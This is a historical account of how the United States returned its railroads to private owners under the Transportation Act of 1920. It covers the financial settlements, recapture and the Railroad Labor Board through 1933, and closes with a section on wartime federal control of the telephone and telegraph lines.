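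The public had also lost patience. An article in the magazine Financial History (2024) finds that most railroad managers, shippers, labor leaders and ordinary citizens tolerated federal control until the Armistice. Afterward, Dixon writes, people wanted to return to a peacetime basis and would no longer submit to control that had often been arbitrary even during the war. He cites no measure of public opinion, and he was not neutral on whether to extend federal control. Still, Congress never came close to granting the five-year extension.

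### Proposals to buy the railroads

Todd, a manufacturer and former congressman, wanted the government to buy the lines. He argued that railroads were a natural monopoly and that thirty years of federal and state regulation had failed to stop their financiers from exploiting the public. He said that two-thirds of the world's governments ran their countries' railways successfully, and that none that had taken them over had ever permanently given them up. He also answered the objection that the government did not know what the railroads were worth, saying that the Interstate Commerce Commission was already valuing them and that federal control could continue until it finished.

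Todd supported a House bill of March 1918 under which the commission would set the price of each railroad from its actual and legitimate cost. Until then the owners would receive 5 percent a year on its estimated value. The government would pay for the lines with bonds, and a new secretary of transportation would run them. Some of Todd's evidence was weak. He told the committee that Britain was about to nationalize its railways, but it did not do so until 1948, and the petitions he submitted carried only 5,000 signatures.

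The railroad unions had a more elaborate plan, known as the Plumb Plan after their lawyer, Glenn Plumb. The government would buy the railroads and lease them to a national corporation with no shareholders. The president would appoint five of its fifteen directors to represent the public, the operating officials would choose five, and the other employees would choose five.

After paying its expenses and fixed charges, the corporation would divide any surplus equally between the government and the employees, with officials drawing dividends at twice the rate of other workers. If the government's half came to more than 5 percent of gross revenue, the Interstate Commerce Commission would have to cut rates enough to absorb the excess. The corporation would also set aside part of its revenue to retire the bonds issued to buy the railroads.

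Plumb's plan was attractive because only railroad workers and the public would profit from the railroads, and the public would receive its share through lower rates in good years. Plumb did not want federal officials to run the lines because he believed government operation was bound to fail in a democracy. Dixon therefore called the plan a form of guild socialism, in which workers manage publicly owned property.

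The main difficulty was the board, on which officials and employees would together hold ten of the fifteen seats. They would also share half of any surplus. Todd, who agreed with most of the employees' plan, complained that it favored one group over the rest of the public. Dixon thought it could work only if railroad employees developed a sense of public responsibility and a level of efficiency that experience gave little reason to expect. But he considered it foolish to dismiss the plan as "Sovietism", because a democracy could choose whatever form of organization served it best.

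Only the Plumb Plan and Todd's plan, among the major plans before the committees, proposed that the government buy the railroads. Congress almost entirely ignored the Plumb Plan. Organized labor supported it, but Dixon found no enthusiasm for it elsewhere. The Interstate Commerce Commission, which had at first taken no side on public ownership, concluded that it would not be "wise or best at this time" for the government to own or operate the railroads.

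### The owners' and investors' plans

The Association of Railway Executives, which spoke for nearly all the companies, asked Congress to require rates high enough to cover expenses, pay a fair return on the value of the property and keep the companies' credit good enough to attract new capital. Under its proposal, the companies would hold federal charters, and the Interstate Commerce Commission would regulate all their rates, including those for trips within one state. The companies could merge if they wished. A new Federal Transportation Board would certify how much revenue they needed and take over most of the commission's other duties.

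The investors organized separately, in the National Association of Owners of Railroad Securities. Its members were mostly institutions that held railroad bonds, such as insurance companies, trust companies and savings banks. The Metropolitan Life Insurance Company, for instance, had about $32 million in the New York Central by 1921. According to Dixon, railroad creditors had never before organized nationally to influence legislation. Although bondholders were usually regarded in law as lenders with no say in management, they were in effect permanent investors who depended on earnings as much as shareholders did, because railroads normally paid off old bonds by selling new ones.

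The final law's rate provisions were closer to what the investors wanted than to what the executives wanted. They came largely from the security owners' plan and from one by the United States Chamber of Commerce, which represented business and shipping interests.

Dixon found the private plans similar in most respects. Nearly everyone wanted private ownership with stronger regulation, fewer and larger railroad systems, federal supervision of new securities and some assurance of adequate revenue. The proposed number of systems ranged from one to thirty-five. Proposals for labor disputes ranged from conciliation boards, which could only help the two sides talk, to compulsory arbitration.

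### Two bills and a moved date

Representative John Esch of Wisconsin led the drafting in the House, and Senator Albert Cummins of Iowa led it in the Senate. The House passed the Esch bill on November 17, 1919, by 203 votes to 115, and the Senate passed the Cummins bill on December 20, by 46 to 30. The bills differed so much that a conference committee of both chambers had to work out the final law. The Senate bill outlawed railroad strikes, while the House bill relied on boards of company and union representatives to settle disputes. The chambers also disagreed about whether the government should keep guaranteeing the railroads' income until they could raise their rates.

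With eleven days left in the year, Congress could not meet Wilson's date of December 31 for returning the railroads. On December 24, Wilson (1919) issued a proclamation releasing them at 12:01 a.m. on March 1, 1920. It restored them "to the possession and control of their respective owners" and directed Hines to settle all claims arising from federal control. *Railroads Go Back March 1* (1919), in a Portland newspaper, reported the explanation that Wilson's secretary, Joseph Tumulty, gave for the delay. He said that Congress had not agreed on a law and that the railroad and express companies were not organized to receive and manage their properties on December 31.

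The same report predicted that the return would raise more legal and financial questions than operating ones, because the administration had kept the staffs of the various lines almost intact. Dixon's account makes the work look harder, since the companies had to turn parts of a national organization back into separate railroads, find their scattered cars and catch up on maintenance.

On Christmas Eve, people at the Capitol told reporters that because of the new date, nobody would try to rush the bill through. By February, according to Dixon, the conferees were hurrying because the proclamation would return the railroads on March 1 with or without a law. Without one, the companies would have lost the government's guarantee of their income while still charging the rates that had left the Treasury with a deficit.

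The conference committee reported a bill on February 18 that dropped the ban on strikes and kept a guaranty of income for six months. The House approved it on February 21 by 250 votes to 150, and the Senate on February 23 by 47 to 17. Wilson signed it on Saturday, February 28, and the owners took back the railroads just after midnight on Sunday night.

### What ended and what continued

Congress wrote Wilson's date into section 200 of the law. In the U.S. Congress' *Transportation Act, 1920* (1920), it also listed the powers under the Federal Control Act that the president could no longer use:

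- operating the railroads, or supervising the companies and their business;
- setting rates, fares and operating practices;
- buying or building boats and other facilities for inland and coastal waterways, or buying railroad cars, engines and terminals;
- operating canals;
- buying railroad securities;
- spending the revolving fund on any of these things.

President Wilson could still carry out the government's existing contracts for railroad equipment and securities, and spend what he needed to settle accounts. Section 200(c) expressly kept the president's 1916 power to seize transportation systems in wartime. Since the United States was still legally at war with Germany, Wilson could arguably have taken the railroads back the next morning, although he would have had no revolving fund to run them.

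The government returned the railroads' own boats along with the railroads, but it kept the vessels it had bought during the war for use on rivers, canals and coastal waters. Section 201 of the Transportation Act of 1920 transferred these to the secretary of war, who had to keep the inland lines running. They were subject to the same transportation laws as private boats.

For the railroads, possession changed hands at a single moment, but the financial ties lasted much longer:

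| Tie between the government and the railroads | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Guaranty of income | August 31, 1920 |
| Ban on cutting wages, or on cutting rates without approval | August 31, 1920 |
| Complaints about rates charged under federal control | One year |
| Repayment of debts other than those for improvements | One year |
| Lawsuits over federal operation | Two years from the signing of the act |
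| Applications for new government loans | Two years |
| Repayment of debts for improvements | Up to ten years |

Section 202 ordered the president to settle all matters arising from federal control as soon as practicable. To do this, he could use the remaining balances of the revolving fund and a 1919 appropriation, money still coming in from federal operation, and another $200 million.

Congress also covered some of the losses of small railroads that the government had left outside federal control or released early. Under section 204, a line that had lost money while operating on its own could have the Interstate Commerce Commission compare each month's result with its average for the same month before the war. If a line had earned $5,000 in an average prewar March and lost $10,000 in March 1919, the commission credited it with $15,000. The commission then subtracted the gains from months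 in which the line had done better than its prewar average, and the Treasury paid any remaining balance to the railroad.

Under section 206, anyone with a claim arising from federal operation could sue an agent named by the president in any court that would have heard a similar suit against the railroad. Pending cases continued with the agent as defendant, and the government paid the judgments. Creditors could not seize a company's property to collect on claims that arose while the government ran the line. Time under federal control did not count toward the deadlines for older claims against the company.

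The government owed many companies part of their compensation, and the companies owed the government for improvements and equipment. Subtracting one debt from the other could have left a railroad without cash on the day it regained independence, so Section 207 limited the subtraction. The president had to leave each company enough to pay its interest, taxes and dividends for the period of federal control, plus working capital of at least one twenty-fourth of its 1919 operating expenses, or about half a month's worth. Companies could repay what they still owed for improvements over ten years at 6 percent interest. They had one year to repay other debts, also at 6 percent, and had to provide collateral for them.

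### Six months of protection

Under section 208, railroads could not reduce any rate before September 1, 1920, without the Interstate Commerce Commission's approval. This protected the companies' revenue, especially from state regulators who might have wanted to return to the old local rates. Section 312 required railroads to pay every employee at least the wage the federal boards had set until the same date, with a penalty of $100 per employee for each day they paid less.

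Together the two provisions kept wages and rates where the government had left them, and the railroads' overall finances had been worsening at those levels. Section 209 therefore continued the government's guarantee of their income for six months, called the guaranty period. A company that wanted the guarantee had to accept its terms in writing by March 15.

For the six months, the government guaranteed a railroad with a contract half of its yearly compensation. A company with a standard return of $10 million was sure of $5 million. If it earned only $3 million, the Treasury paid the other $2 million. If it earned $6 million, it had to give the Treasury the extra $1 million, unless it needed the money for interest and other fixed charges. The commission decided how much maintenance a company could count as an expense and struck out unreasonable charges, so that a railroad could not inflate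 its costs and have the Treasury cover them.

Thirty-nine of the largest railroads turned the offer down, preferring to keep whatever they earned and bear any loss. Most companies could not afford that risk, and Dixon believed that widespread financial disaster would have followed if Congress had left them all to their own resources at once.

Under section 210, Congress also provided $300 million for loans to railroads, and this fund had to cover the court judgments as well. A railroad applied to the Interstate Commerce Commission, which had to find that the company needed the loan to serve the public and could probably repay it. The Treasury then lent the money for up to five years at 6 percent, against adequate security.

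### The permanent rules

The rest of the act permanently changed railroad regulation. Instead of adopting the Senate's ban on strikes, Congress created the Railroad Labor Board. The president appointed its nine members with the Senate's consent: three from a list of workers' nominees, three from a list of the companies' nominees, and three to represent the public. Railroads and their employees first had to try to settle a dispute in conference. If they failed, the board could decide it after considering factors such as the cost of living, pay in other industries and the hazards of the work. Five members had to agree, and in a wage case at least one of the five had to represent the public. The board could also suspend a pay raise that both sides had accepted if it thought the raise would force up railroad rates. But it could not enforce its decisions. If a company or a union ignored one, the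 board could only investigate and publish its finding.

Congress now required the Interstate Commerce Commission to set rates so that the railroads of the country, or of each region, would together earn a fair return on the value of their property, provided that they ran their lines honestly and efficiently. Congress set the target at 5.5 percent for the first two years and let the commission add up to half a percentage point for improvements. The target gave no single company a claim on the Treasury if it earned less.

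A group target did not solve the old problem of unequal earnings among competing railroads. Railroads that compete for the same freight have to charge the same rates, or the cheaper one takes the traffic. Suppose two lines connect the same cities and each has property worth $100 million, but one has a poor location and light traffic. At rates that earn the weaker line $5 million, its rival might earn $9 million. Before the war, the commission had often refused general rate increases partly because they would have made the strongest lines too profitable.

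Congress dealt with this through a rule called recapture. A railroad that earned more than 6 percent on the value of its property had to give the government half of the excess. In the example, 6 percent is $6 million, so the stronger line had an excess of $3 million. It paid $1.5 million to the commission and put the other $1.5 million into its own reserve, from which it could pay dividends, interest and rent in poor years. Once the reserve reached 5 percent of the property's value, or $5 million here, the company could spend its share of any further excess as it liked. The commission could use its share only to make loans to railroads that needed capital, or to buy equipment and lease it to them.

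The act also removed legal obstacles that had hampered the Railroads' War Board in 1917. With the commission's approval, railroads could now pool traffic or earnings, buy control of one another and merge without violating the antitrust laws. The commission had to draw up a plan for combining the country's railroads into a limited number of competing systems, but companies did not have to join. The government had merged four express companies during the war, and Congress let them apply to remain one company. They had already asked the Justice Department whether doing so would be illegal.

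Railroads now needed a certificate from the commission to build a new line or abandon an old one. A company official who knowingly broke this rule faced up to three years in prison.

Other sections gave the commission many of the powers McAdoo had used, but without federal possession of the railroads. In a car shortage, traffic jam or other emergency, it could, without first holding a hearing, send cars wherever they were needed regardless of owner, order railroads to share terminals, and limit freight by embargoes or permits. When the country was at war or threatened with war, the president could certify traffic as essential to national defense, and the commission had to give it priority. A president facing another breakdown like the one in 1917 would therefore have less need to seize the railroads.

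### Why the owners went along

The owners could not veto the return of their railroads, and Congress could regulate them without their consent. Only the guaranty required a company's signature. The executives and investors could have fought the law as a whole, but mostly did not.

The railroads concentrated their opposition on recapture, the proposal that the government take half of a company's excess earnings. Their lawyers told the congressional committees that money earned from reasonable rates belonged to the company, so taking it without payment was unconstitutional, even if the company was called a trustee for the government. They also argued that customers of a prosperous line should not have to pay for transportation somewhere else. Supporters replied that rates high enough to keep weak lines running would give strong lines profits they had done nothing special to earn. Some early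 state charters had required railroads to hand over profits above a set limit, and the wartime excess profits tax worked on the same principle. Dixon thought the tax was a good comparison but gave the charters little weight, because few companies had ever reached the limits and no court had tested them.

The executives had no better answer to the problem of weak and strong lines. They wanted Congress to require rates that would support an average railroad. Weaker lines would have to manage as best they could, and Congress would decide later what to do about the strong ones. Dixon thought the executives were unwilling to face the issue.

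Recapture also threatened fewer companies than a reader of the lawyers' arguments might think. By one calculation, 109 of the 162 largest railroad systems had earned less than 6 percent on their investment in the three years before federal control. These companies were unlikely to face recapture soon, but they could expect more revenue soon from the instruction to raise rates enough to yield a fair return.

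The owners were also choosing between this law and worse alternatives. McAdoo's extension would have left them with fixed payments and growing debts, and a government purchase would have ended their ownership. A return on March 1 without legislation would have left them paying federal wages with no guaranty, loans or time to repay what they owed. Under the law, the companies regained control of their lines, with six months of guaranteed income and a commission required to consider whether they were earning enough. In exchange, they accepted federal decisions about mergers, abandonments and profits that no American railroad had faced before the war.

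## What the return cost and which rules stayed, 1920–1933

The owners took back the railroads on March 1, 1920, but settling the accounts lasted much longer, and one dispute was still in court in 1933. Over the same period, Congress abandoned two of the main rules it had written in 1920.

### The bill

James C. Davis, who became director general of railroads in March 1921, spent his term settling accounts. He gave President Coolidge an estimate of the final cost, which Time printed. Expenses during the 26 months of federal control had exceeded receipts by $1,123.5 million. These expenses must include the owners' rent, because the lines took in more than they cost to run. The guaranty period had cost another $536 million. The companies also claimed $768,003,274 for undermaintenance, arguing that the government had returned their property in worse repair than it had taken it.

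If every railroad had accepted the guaranty and merely broken even, it would have cost the Treasury half a year's rent, about $473 million. The Treasury paid more than that even though 39 of the largest railroads had turned the guaranty down, so the companies that accepted it most likely spent more on running trains that summer than they earned.

Published totals for federal control differ by more than a billion dollars, mainly because they count different things:

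| Total | What it counts |
|---|---|
| More than $900 million | Dixon's 1922 figure for the shortfall during federal control |
| $1,123.5 million | Davis's later figure for the same shortfall |
| $1,659.5 million | Davis's shortfall plus the guaranty period |
| $2,427.5 million | The same, plus every undermaintenance claim at face value |

Davis had settled many more accounts by the time he reported, which probably explains some of the gap between his figure and Dixon's. The last total is too high because the government paid only part of what the companies claimed. *Financial History* puts the payments to the companies for income and upkeep at just over $1 billion. That cannot be the whole rent, which came to about $2 billion over 26 months. It is probably another version of the shortfall.

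### How a company proved undermaintenance

Under the standard contract, the government met its duty of repair by spending as much on upkeep as the railroad had before the war, adjusted for changes in costs and use. For example, if a railroad had spent $10 million a year on upkeep in the three base years, and wages and material prices had since risen by 80 percent, the government had to spend $18 million a year, or $39 million over the 26 months of federal control. If it had spent only $36 million, the company could claim $3 million.

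The two sides disagreed most about how hard people had worked. The owners argued that even after adjusting for prices and hours, the government's money had bought less upkeep because workers got less done in an hour than before the war, which the owners called the "inefficiency of labor". If half of the $39 million should have gone to labor and each hour produced a tenth less work, the company would ask for about $2.2 million more, raising its claim by nearly three-quarters. The change in output per hour was much harder to establish than the change in wages.

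Harding (1921), in *Special Message to Congress on the Financial Problem of the Railroads*, described an informal compromise. The companies would drop the labor argument in return for quick settlements, but could raise it again in court if talks failed. They had a strong reason to accept, because the government had so far let only companies with final settlements repay their debts for wartime improvements over several years. A railroad that held out for a better settlement went without that relief when many were short of cash.

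By July 1921 the government had settled claims of $225.6 million for $68.1 million, or about 30 cents on the dollar. At that rate, the $768 million claimed for undermaintenance would have cost about $232 million. This is a rough estimate, because the settlements Harding reported also covered unpaid rent and depreciation, and the companies that settled first may have been those that most needed the money.

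### The Reading Railroad's account

The Philadelphia & Reading Railway settled with the government on June 30, 1922. The U.S. Supreme Court later printed the account in *United States v. Reading Co.* (1926). The figures below come from the government's books, which the final payment was based on.

| Item | Owed to the company | Owed by the company |
|---|---|---|
| Rent still unpaid, with interest on completed improvements | $13.7 million | |
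| Collections and bills from before federal control, and similar accounts | | $5.1 million |
| Materials, supplies and retired property | $3.2 million | |
| Improvements, new equipment, interest and small items | | $26.9 million |
| Depreciation of equipment | $3.8 million | |
| Undermaintenance | $3.3 million | |
| Balance | | $8.0 million |

The company paid the government $8 million even though it had a valid claim for undermaintenance. It owed $13.8 million for improvements to its property and $12.7 million for equipment the government had assigned to it, and the government had already advanced it $23.5 million of its $36.8 million rent.

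The government's undermaintenance figure, $3,298,851.89, was slightly higher than the company's own claim and exactly the amount needed to bring the balance down to $8,000,000.00. The two sides had probably agreed on a round sum and adjusted this figure to fit, so it is poor evidence of the track's condition. They disagreed far more about materials and supplies, for which the company claimed $4.5 million and the government allowed $1.2 million.

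The Southern Railway settled in June 1921, but the New Haven did not settle until October 1923. A company that had never signed a standard contract settled in September 1922 for a balance of $50,000, according to a later opinion by Judge Littleton. The Reading had signed its compensation contract only on February 18, 1920, as Campbell (1925) noted in the Court of Claims. By then the government had run the line for almost the entire period the contract covered.

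The Reading had carried troops and their baggage before the takeover, and the War Department later recovered $14,236.04 that it wrongly believed it had overpaid. When the Reading sued, the government argued that the company had given up the claim in the final settlement of 1922, but the U.S. Supreme Court held that the settlement covered only debts arising from federal control.

After March 1920, the Railroad Administration's only work was settling accounts, according to the National Archives' *Records of the United States Railroad Administration*. The secretary of the treasury served as its director general from January 1926, and the agency formally closed on July 1, 1939.

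### What small railroads could claim

The Marion & Rye Valley Railway, which the government had taken over only on paper, lost its claim for compensation in 1926. The Supreme Court found that the company had lost nothing that required payment, so it did not decide whether the government had legally taken the line. A company with a standard contract did not have to prove a loss, because its rent was fixed by formula.

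Congress was more generous to short lines that had run their own trains during federal control. Under section 204 of the 1920 law, 461 companies claimed payment for a "deficit" in that period. The law did not make clear whether a deficit meant an actual loss or a worse result than before the war. A line whose monthly earnings fell from $10,000 before the war to $6,000 during it had a $4,000 deficit only in the second sense.

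The Interstate Commerce Commission twice changed its test for paying railroads. In 1920 it required an actual loss. After railroads protested, it ruled in February 1922 that a fall in income was enough, and over the next two and a half years it approved payments to 71 companies on that basis. Then the commission's membership changed, and in October 1925 it went back to requiring an actual loss.

The Butte, Anaconda & Pacific Railway in Montana had received $487,116.31 under the 1922 rule and had spent it, partly on dividends. The commission canceled the award in 1927, and the government sued for the money in 1929. In 1933 the Supreme Court let the railway keep it. Justice Brandeis reasoned that the officials had made a considered judgment about a hard question, which was different from paying by mistake. He also reasoned that Congress had provided no way to appeal the commission's decisions,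 so neither the government nor a railroad could reopen one, even if it was wrong. He did not say which meaning of "deficit" was correct.

### The Labor Board and the 1922 strike

In 1921 the Railroad Labor Board, which could not enforce its decisions, approved deep wage cuts across the industry. In 1922 it cut the pay of repair and maintenance workers by another 7 cents an hour, an average of 12 percent. Some railroads were also sending repair work to non-union firms. On July 1, 1922, about 400,000 workers went on strike.

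Two days later the board declared that the strikers had forfeited their rights under the 1920 law, and it encouraged the railroads to hire permanent replacements. This made it hard for the board to act as a neutral referee. Ben Hooper, its chairman, compared his job to calming a den of lions and tigers with his bare hands. The board's July 14 conference failed, and the companies rejected a compromise that President Harding proposed two weeks later.

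In his *Address to Congress on Railroad and Coal Strikes* on August 18, Harding (1922) called the two strikes "so menacing to the nation's welfare" that he had to bring them before Congress. He asked for a law that would make the board's decisions enforceable. He could not seize the railroads as Wilson had, because the 1916 law allowed this only in time of war and the United States had made peace in 1921. His attorney general instead obtained a court order against the strike on September 1, and many of the workers eventually settled with individual railroads.

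Congress abolished the Railroad Labor Board instead of strengthening it. The Railway Labor Act of May 20, 1926, which came out of negotiations between the large railroads and the unions, replaced it with a Board of Mediation, whose main task was to help the two sides reach agreement. Parts of that system survive in the U.S. Code's *Railway Labor* chapter, which provides for a National Mediation Board and for emergency boards that investigate disputes threatening to stop service. The chapter now also covers airlines.

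### Why recapture failed

Congress meant recapture to work alongside rates that gave the railroads as a group a fair return, but the group took five years to earn one. The commission lowered the target return from 6 percent to 5.75 percent in 1922.

| Year | Operating income as a share of estimated property value |
|---|---|
| 1920 | 0.1% |
| 1921 | 3.3% |
| 1922 | 4.1% |
| 1924 | 5.2% |
| 1925 | 5.9% |

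The railroads' own association published the figures for the first three years. *Transportation and communication in the United States 1925* gives those for 1924 and 1925. It also reports that in 1925 southern railroads earned 11.9 percent, eastern ones 5.4 percent and western ones 5 percent. Recapture was designed for prosperous railroads like the southern lines.

The Supreme Court upheld recapture in *Dayton-Goose Creek Railway Co. v. United States* (1924). The Court reasoned that a railroad had no constitutional right to more than a fair return, so it held any excess as a trustee rather than as its owner. *Time* called this the third ruling in recent months in favor of the 1920 law.

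After the Court's approval, how much each railroad owed still depended on the value of its property, and Time's *Rail Earnings* reported that the two sides disagreed about how to measure it. A railroad that earned $7 million on property worth $100 million would owe the government half of the $1 million it earned above 6 percent. If the same property were valued at $130 million, using postwar prices, 6 percent would be $7.8 million and the railroad would owe nothing. The railroads therefore argued for current prices, and in 1929 the Supreme Court ruled in a case over the St. Louis & O'Fallon Railway that the commission had to take them into account. After trying to enforce the rule for a decade, the commission itself condemned it as unenforceable, but Time reported that it kept bringing cases because the law required it to.

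During the Depression, railroads had much less income to recapture. The Interstate Commerce Commission reported that the largest railroads lost $70.7 million in the second quarter of 1932, after earning $32.6 million in the same quarter of 1931. In June, the *Emergency Railroad Transportation Act, 1933* repealed recapture and returned the money railroads had already paid. The act's first part gave the government new temporary powers over the railroads, this time because of the Depression.

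### The barges the government kept

The government kept its wartime river fleet in 1920. It had bought or built much of the fleet itself, so there were no private owners to return it to. In 1924 Congress put the boats under a government-owned company, the Inland Waterways Corporation. The corporation carried freight on the Mississippi and other rivers until the government sold the business in 1953.

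### Did the government's powers shrink back?

The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that government expands in a national emergency and then contracts, but never all the way back to where it would otherwise have been, a process he compared to a ratchet. He was interested mainly in how many economic decisions officials could control, and that number may grow even when spending falls. The railroads offer a good test of his argument because Congress listed many of the powers it was ending and keeping.

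| Power | Before the war | After March 1920 | End of 1933 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the railroads | None | Ended | None |
| Seizing transportation in wartime | From August 1916 | Kept | Kept |
| Regulating rates | Commission could block increases | Commission also had to aim for a fair return | Kept, without the fixed target |
| Taking excess earnings | None | Half above 6 percent | Repealed |
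| Intervening in labor disputes | Mediation | Board could rule but not enforce | Mediation |
| Approving mergers, new lines and closures | No general power | Commission | Commission |
| Running river barges | None | War Department | Government company |

Higgs is right about the table as a whole, since federal officials controlled more railroad decisions in 1933 than in 1916. But federal possession of the railroads, the most drastic power, ended completely. Of the two most contested additions of 1920, recapture lasted thirteen years and the Labor Board lasted six. Much more was left over from the war in 1921 than in 1934, so the ratchet would have looked stronger at the earlier date.

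It is also unclear how much of the remainder came from the war. Higgs's claim is about what would have happened without the emergency, and several historians have traced the 1920 rules to older disputes. Gabriel Kolko, in *Railroads and Regulation* (1965), argued that railroad executives had wanted federal regulation since the nineteenth century, partly to protect themselves from competition and from the states. K. Austin Kerr, in *American Railroad Politics, 1914–1920* (1968), treated federal control and the 1920 law as stages in a longer contest among shippers, companies and unions over rates and wages.

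Congress would probably have passed some of these rules in the 1920s without a war. It had provided for voluntary arbitration of railroad labor disputes as early as 1888, and federal mediators settled 58 of the 71 disputes they handled between 1913 and 1917. Before the war, the Interstate Commerce Commission was already valuing the railroads and struggling with the unequal earnings that led to recapture. After the Armistice, the railroads' owners asked for federal charters and federal control of local rates.

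The war still affected what Congress passed. By 1920 the railroads had a much higher wage bill and owed the Treasury large sums, and Congress had to act before a fixed date. Congress would have had no reason to guarantee the companies' income without federal control, and rates might not have needed to rise so far or so fast without the wartime wage increases.

Higgs's strongest evidence is the 1916 power to seize railroads, which the government kept after returning them in 1920. The power survived every revision, and presidents used it to take over railroads again in the 1940s and in 1950. Congress had passed it more than seven months before declaring war, so on a strict reading it was not a wartime power that outlasted the war. But it was part of an army bill passed while much of the world was fighting, and it had no use except in war.

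## Telephones, radio and an arms factory, 1917–1920

During the First World War the United States government also ran the country's telephone and telegraph lines, private radio stations, and the Smith & Wesson arms factory in Springfield, Massachusetts. Each left federal control differently from the railroads. Congress returned the telephone lines by a fixed date, the radio stations went to a company formed after the Navy took them over, and the government gave up the arms factory soon after the fighting stopped.

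### Why the government took the wires

On July 2, 1918, three members of President Wilson's cabinet asked a House committee for power over the telegraph, telephone, cable and radio systems. Newton Baker, the secretary of war, did not consider taking the wires a military necessity "at this minute", but thought it might become one the next minute. Josephus Daniels, the secretary of the navy, wanted government control to be permanent. Albert Burleson, the postmaster general, had recommended for years that the Post Office take over the telegraph and telephone. He predicted that if the government managed the wires as well as it managed the mail, it would probably never return them.

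Their testimony appears in the Federal Communications Commission's *Control of Telephone Communications* (1937), which also reprints internal letters from the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T). AT&T controlled the Bell System, a group of telephone companies that covered most of the country.

On July 16, Congress passed a joint resolution that let the president take over the wires whenever he thought it necessary for national security or defense. He had to give them up once he proclaimed the exchange of ratifications of a peace treaty, whereas Congress had allowed up to 21 months beyond that point for the railroads. Wilson used the new power on July 22, and Burleson took possession at midnight on July 31.

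Burleson appointed three officials to a Wire Control Board, with himself as chairman. They had other government jobs and soon fell behind. In February 1919 an AT&T vice president passed on gossip from Washington that the desk of the member in charge of finances was "buried with papers".

The companies' own officers ran the lines throughout. From January 1919 they worked under an operating board of four company men. Its chairman, Union N. Bethell, was AT&T's first vice president, and most of his senior staff held the same jobs at AT&T, which paid their salaries. William McAdoo, by contrast, had made his railroad managers give up their company positions.

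### The contract with AT&T

AT&T wrote its own compensation terms after long talks with Burleson, who accepted them on October 5, 1918. The government promised to pay the interest on the Bell companies' debts, and to pay dividends at their average rate for 1915 to 1917, about $65.1 million a year in all. It would also pay the cost of any new capital it asked the companies to raise.

The government also had to cover all the expenses of the business, including taxes, repairs and a 4.5 percent fee that the local Bell companies paid AT&T for equipment, patents and advice. Each year it had to set aside 5.72 percent of the book value of the telephone plant for depreciation, and any of that money the companies did not need for replacements went into new Bell property.

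Burleson calculated that the companies with contracts received 93.82 percent of what the railroad formula would have given them, counting depreciation. But some regulators might have allowed them less. In a rate case in Birmingham, Alabama, the local Bell company asked for depreciation of 5.75 percent, and the city argued for slightly under 4. The company's lawyer wanted a copy of the federal contract to show the state commission.

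The government charged $60.2 million for depreciation of Bell property over the year. At 4 percent it would have charged about $42 million. The $18 million difference is more than the whole Bell shortfall, which AT&T put at $13.4 million. Birmingham's figure may well have been too low, but whether the telephones made or lost money depended heavily on a depreciation rate that Burleson had accepted from the company.

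### Higher rates and *Dakota Central*

Congress had given Burleson no money to run the wires, and wages and material prices were rising, so he raised charges on the advice of the operating board and company officials. In late summer 1918 he introduced fees for connecting a telephone. Long-distance rates rose by roughly 20 percent in January 1919, according to Broadband Breakfast's *While Most Countries Put Telephones Inside the Post Office, America Tried That*, and local rates followed in March.

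The Bell companies had been seeking such increases one state at a time. Several states now went to court to stop the increases. AT&T lent the Post Office its general solicitor, who helped write the government's defense.

South Dakota sued in January 1919 to keep the Dakota Central Telephone Company and others from charging Burleson's rates on calls within the state. The companies answered that they had no interest in the dispute, since the government now ran the lines and kept the revenue. The state's supreme court ruled for South Dakota, and the case went to the U.S. Supreme Court as *Dakota Central Telephone Company et al. v. State of South Dakota* (1919).

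The dispute was over a clause of the 1918 resolution that preserved the states' "lawful police regulations". South Dakota argued that the phrase covered rates, because the states had always regulated telephone rates under their police power. Congress had expressly let the president set railroad rates but had included no such provision for telephones. It had also barred the states from interfering with the companies' stocks and bonds, which would have been unnecessary if "police regulations" meant only rules on health, safety and morals.

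The U.S. Supreme Court rejected these arguments on June 2, 1919, the same day it decided the North Dakota railroad case. Chief Justice Edward White reasoned that a state's power over rates comes from a company's duty to charge its customers reasonably. While the government was providing the service and collecting the money, the state had no company to regulate. He thought Congress had protected the companies' stocks and bonds to strengthen federal control, so it made no sense to read that protection as a limit on that control.

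South Dakota also argued that the new long-distance rates could not serve any war purpose, because Burleson had ordered them on December 13, 1918, a month after the Armistice. White refused to consider whether conditions had justified the president's use of the power, or what his motives were. He held that these were matters of executive discretion, and that the courts could not correct an abuse of it. Justice Brandeis dissented without giving reasons. The ruling left the president and Congress to decide whether the emergency was over.

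### Which rates outlasted government control

At first, AT&T did not want its property back quickly. In February 1919 its president, Theodore Vail, wrote to the heads of the Bell companies that he was urging an extension of federal control. He warned that if the lines came back without new legislation, the companies would still have the higher expenses while the states might cancel the higher rates.

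After the Armistice, Burleson still hoped for permanent government ownership of the wires. In his covering letter, *AS Burleson to Woodrow Wilson*, he told the president that the enclosed paper gave reasons for it. By April 28 he had given up. According to the newspaper report *Relinquish Control of Wires*, he recommended that Wilson return the ocean cables at once, and the telegraph and telephone as soon as Congress had passed a law to protect the companies.

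Vail began campaigning for the return in May and pushed harder after the Supreme Court upheld the rates. The companies wanted Congress to keep Burleson's rates in force for a year unless a state commission changed them sooner. On June 6 Vail and an officer of the independent telephone companies telegraphed every state commission to ask for support, and Bell representatives visited many of the commissioners.

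An AT&T vice president reported that a great majority of the commissions had replied favorably. New York's did not, and its chairman, Charles Hill, objected that Burleson had set the rates hastily, largely through officials of the companies that would collect them. Hill saw no reason why companies should profit from a temporary seizure "for alleged military purposes".

Under the act of July 11, 1919, the government gave up control of the telephone and telegraph lines at midnight on July 31. Congress kept the rates that Burleson had set before June 6 in force for four months after that, unless state or local authorities changed them first.

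Staff at the Federal Communications Commission later concluded that the Bell companies had kept the benefit of the higher rates while the government kept the deficit. The commission was investigating AT&T at the time, and its own figures give a more mixed picture. They compare yearly earnings with the book cost of the telephone plant:

| Return on plant | 1917 | 1918 | 1919 | 1920 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
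| AT&T long-distance lines | 14.1% | 12.1% | 16.4% | 18.3% |
| Local Bell companies | 5.6% | 4.6% | 4.5% | 3.9% |

Long-distance service became much more profitable after the rate increase. The local companies, which owned far more property, did not recover in 1919 or 1920, so their new rates probably did little more than offset higher costs.

### Closing the wire accounts

The government earned $76.8 million from the wires after expenses and owed the companies $89.7 million, including interest. Administrative costs brought the deficit to $13.1 million. The railroad deficit was more than 80 times as large. Burleson blamed the lawsuits that had delayed the new rates, and claimed that a few more months of operation would have removed the deficit. The commission's staff put more weight on the compensation contract. They doubted that government inefficiency was the cause, because the same people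 had run the Bell System before, during and after federal control.

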